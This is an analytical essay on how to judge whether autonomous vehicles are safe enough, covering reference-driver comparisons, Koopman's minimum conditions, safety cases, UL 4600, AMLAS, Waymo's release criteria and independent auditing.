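Whether a car counts as safe enough can depend on whether it is compared with a reference driver or assessed on its behaviour. Suppose a car passes parked vans near a school at 40 km/h and a child steps out 12 metres ahead. The car responds in 0.5 seconds. The reference driver, a model of an attentive human travelling at the same speed, responds in 0.75 seconds, and both brake at 7 m/s². The car hits the child at about 21 km/h and the reference driver at about 31 km/h, so the car does better in the comparison. But a careful person might have passed the vans at 25 km/h and stopped within 9 metres, so an assessment of the car's behaviour could fail it for driving too fast.

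Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from behind a parked SUV on a street full of double-parked vehicles during school drop-off. Koopman criticises Waymo's attentive-driver model, NIEON, for modelling a driver's response only once the conflict is visible. Outside a school, the speed a driver chooses before that moment may matter more than reaction time.

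The guidance creates no new obligations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). UN Regulation 185 will probably be in force by then. Letting manufacturers choose a method suits the variety of driving systems, but they should also have to report what the result would be under the alternative, because otherwise they can choose the comparison that favours their car.

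### The case for deploying early

The main argument for early deployment is that human drivers keep killing people while safer cars are unavailable. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 was 36,640 American road deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 for deploying cars that are only modestly safer than human drivers, for example by 10%, and improving them in use.

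Suppose driverless cars replaced a fifth of American driving, which at the 2025 rate involves about 7,300 deaths a year. If the cars were 10% safer in the first year and improved by ten percentage points each year, they would prevent about 26,000 deaths in eight years. Waiting to deploy them until they were 90% safer would prevent none of those deaths. The loss would be greater if the cars needed road experience to improve.

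It is hard to know that a car is 10% safer. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 95% confidence would take roughly 29 billion miles of driving. That is more than 100 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026. A regulator who applied the 10% rule to a new system would therefore have to rely on predictions, and the cars might turn out to be 10% less safe.

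Some supporters would go further and accept more deaths now if that brought much safer cars sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this puts present road users at risk for a benefit that future ones may never receive. The argument for deploying a car that is already safer does not depend on this trade. It is strongest where injury data support it, as they do for Waymo in its current cities.

### Why a better average may not be enough

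Koopman accepts that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but considers this only one of several conditions. In another of Koopman's thought experiments, road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. Koopman doubts that anyone would accept this as a success.

The objection is partly about negligence. A human driver who runs red lights can lose their licence however many miles they have driven without a crash, and Koopman wants the same standard for software. The objection is also about shifting risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Those pedestrians face more danger without having chosen the ride or benefiting from it. A European Commission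 ethics report of 2020 likewise recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls.

Koopman therefore proposes a set of minimum conditions, and doing better on one cannot make up for failing another. They include better average safety, defensive driving, obeying traffic rules, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. They also cover the whole transport system, because cheap robotaxis could draw people away from safer buses and trains.

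One objection to strict conditions is that they can lead to more deaths by delaying deployment. If a fleet would prevent 20,000 deaths a year but cause 20 more among cyclists, keeping it off the road until engineers fixed the problem could result in far more deaths than it prevented. Koopman partly avoids this by ruling out only a "substantive" increase, but someone must still decide what counts as substantive.

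Koopman also often argues from what the public will accept, but public outrage does not prove that a policy is wrong. The argument about fairness is better, and so is the point that many of these dangers are avoidable. A company can keep its cars away from stopped school buses or closed lanes without giving up most of the lives they save elsewhere. A company that fails one condition should therefore usually have to narrow its service and fix the problem by a deadline. A complete ban should be reserved for dangers the company cannot isolate.

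### A safety case for a pedestrian crossing

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. Engineers then look for reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence. These challenges are often called defeaters. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes criteria for the car's overall record from criteria for particular scenarios, and the example below concerns a single scenario.

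Suppose human drivers hit a person on a marked crossing once in every 10 million encounters. The developer claims that its car will do so at most half as often, or 5 times in 100 million encounters, within its operational design domain (ODD).

| Claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the person too late at most 3 times in 10 million encounters | Recorded drives and track tests | Do the tests include enough children and wheelchair users? |
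| It detects the person but fails to give way at most once in 10 million | Simulation, checked on a track | Do real pedestrians hesitate more than simulated ones? |
| The brakes fail at most once in 10 million | Fault analysis and hardware tests | Could one cause disable both brake controllers? |
| At most one failure in ten leads to a collision, because people usually step back | Records of near misses with human drivers | Do people expect a driverless car to stop, and so take less care? |

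The first three limits add up to 5 failures in 10 million encounters. If a tenth of those lead to collisions, the car hits someone 5 times in 100 million encounters, which meets the target. The argument also assumes that the table lists every way the car can fail. The table leaves out, for example, a car that stops on the crossing and forces people to walk round it into traffic.

Challenging a claim can reveal large gaps in its evidence. Ten million test encounters without a late detection would support the first claim with 95% confidence. But if only 3% of those encounters involved children, the same result would show only that the car detects children too late in fewer than 100 of every 10 million encounters with them, which is 33 times the limit for all encounters. The developer therefore needs a separate claim for children, with its own evidence.

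The fourth claim is the easiest to overlook because it concerns people rather than the car. If a third of failures, instead of a tenth, led to collisions, the car would hit people about 17 times in 100 million encounters. That is more often than the human drivers in the example, even though every component would still meet its limit.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. Koopman was one of its main contributors. The standard requires a safety case but sets no passing score and doesn't require a specific road test. Much of it lists topics and common mistakes, and a developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. For the crossing, the lists could prompt engineers to consider people in unusual clothes or postures. They help reveal omissions, but a developer can still answer every item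 with weak evidence.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case remains true in use. For example, if the safety case allows a certain rate of late detections per encounter, the developer counts late detections on the road and investigates when the rate exceeds that limit.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a narrower problem. Researchers led by Richard Hawkins at the University of York published it in 2021. It gives developers a template for the safety argument at each of six stages, shown here for the pedestrian detector.

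| Stage | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|
| Scope | The detector's role in the car and the streets where it will work |
| Requirements | Why a certain detection rate and position error would make the crossing safe |
| Data | That the images are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced enough |
| Learning | The choice of model and how the developers trained it |
| Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept separate from training |
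| Deployment | That it still works with the car's real cameras, computers and other software |

Hawkins's stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 goes from a hazard to a set of images in much the same way. AMLAS makes a missing step easy to see, but the strength of the argument still depends on how closely the detection rate is tied to actual safety. The approach is also harder to apply to an end-to-end driving model, which has no separate detector.

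### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Its own approach uses twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and testing | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
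| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; collision rates; impeded progress; traffic rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity risks |
| Problems that come to light | Conservative estimates of how much harm software bugs could cause; risk management; field safety |

Some criteria measure the car's driving. For example, Waymo compares predicted collision rates with human rates at each level of severity, and measures compliance with some traffic rules per mile or per encounter. The "impeded progress" criterion covers improper stops and cars that staff have to retrieve. Other criteria check whether engineers have completed a process, such as resolving every relevant bug.

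Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. The board can limit the risk by excluding driving in dense fog, restricting it in particular cities, capping the fleet's mileage or introducing the software gradually.

This is much more specific than a promise to be safe, but it differs from Koopman's proposal because the board weighs the results together. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments. This approach lets the board make a sensible judgement when one measure is unreliable, but it could also let a good collision rate outweigh a repeated traffic violation. Outsiders cannot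 tell how often this happens, because the paper leaves out the targets.

### Why a convincing safety case can be wrong

People who have to show that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The independent adviser had approved the case without checking it properly.

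Waymo tries to reduce this bias by separating the people who write its safety case from those who developed and ran its safety methods. Company experts check the text, and a third, independent reviewer looks for bias. But that reviewer also works at Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues don't report how many errors this process finds. The process would be stronger if Waymo rewarded a separate team for showing that the car is unsafe and published how many of that team's challenges led to changes.

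Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to challenge a developer's safety argument. The Joint Research Centre calls for independent, external auditors but recognises the problem of protecting trade secrets. Auditors could inspect the full evidence in confidence, while the company published its claims, targets and unresolved challenges. Outside review under the UN rules is too new for anyone to know whether it catches dangerous mistakes.

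An outside assessor may still hesitate to displease the company paying for the review. The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with 473 factories there. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Regulators could pay for safety-case reviews in the same way. But a pollution reading is easier to recheck than an argument about rare crashes, so the benefit might be smaller.

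Developers can use safety performance indicators to test assumptions, such as the assumption that pedestrians usually step back. European Commission research summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tested possible indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This promising result shows that the indicator can identify dangerous moments, but it doesn't show that monitoring it prevents crashes.

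Software updates can also make a safety case out of date. Waymo uses results from earlier releases only where they remain relevant to the new release's behaviour, and it monitors each gradual rollout. This monitoring can catch frequent problems but not a moderate rise in injuries. At Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release that doubled the rate would have only a 15% chance of three or more such crashes in its first million miles.

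Developers can reduce this risk by linking each claim to the software version that supports it, and treating the claim as unproven when a relevant part changes. But engineers have to recognise which parts are relevant, and in Waymo's school-bus fault the connection was indirect.
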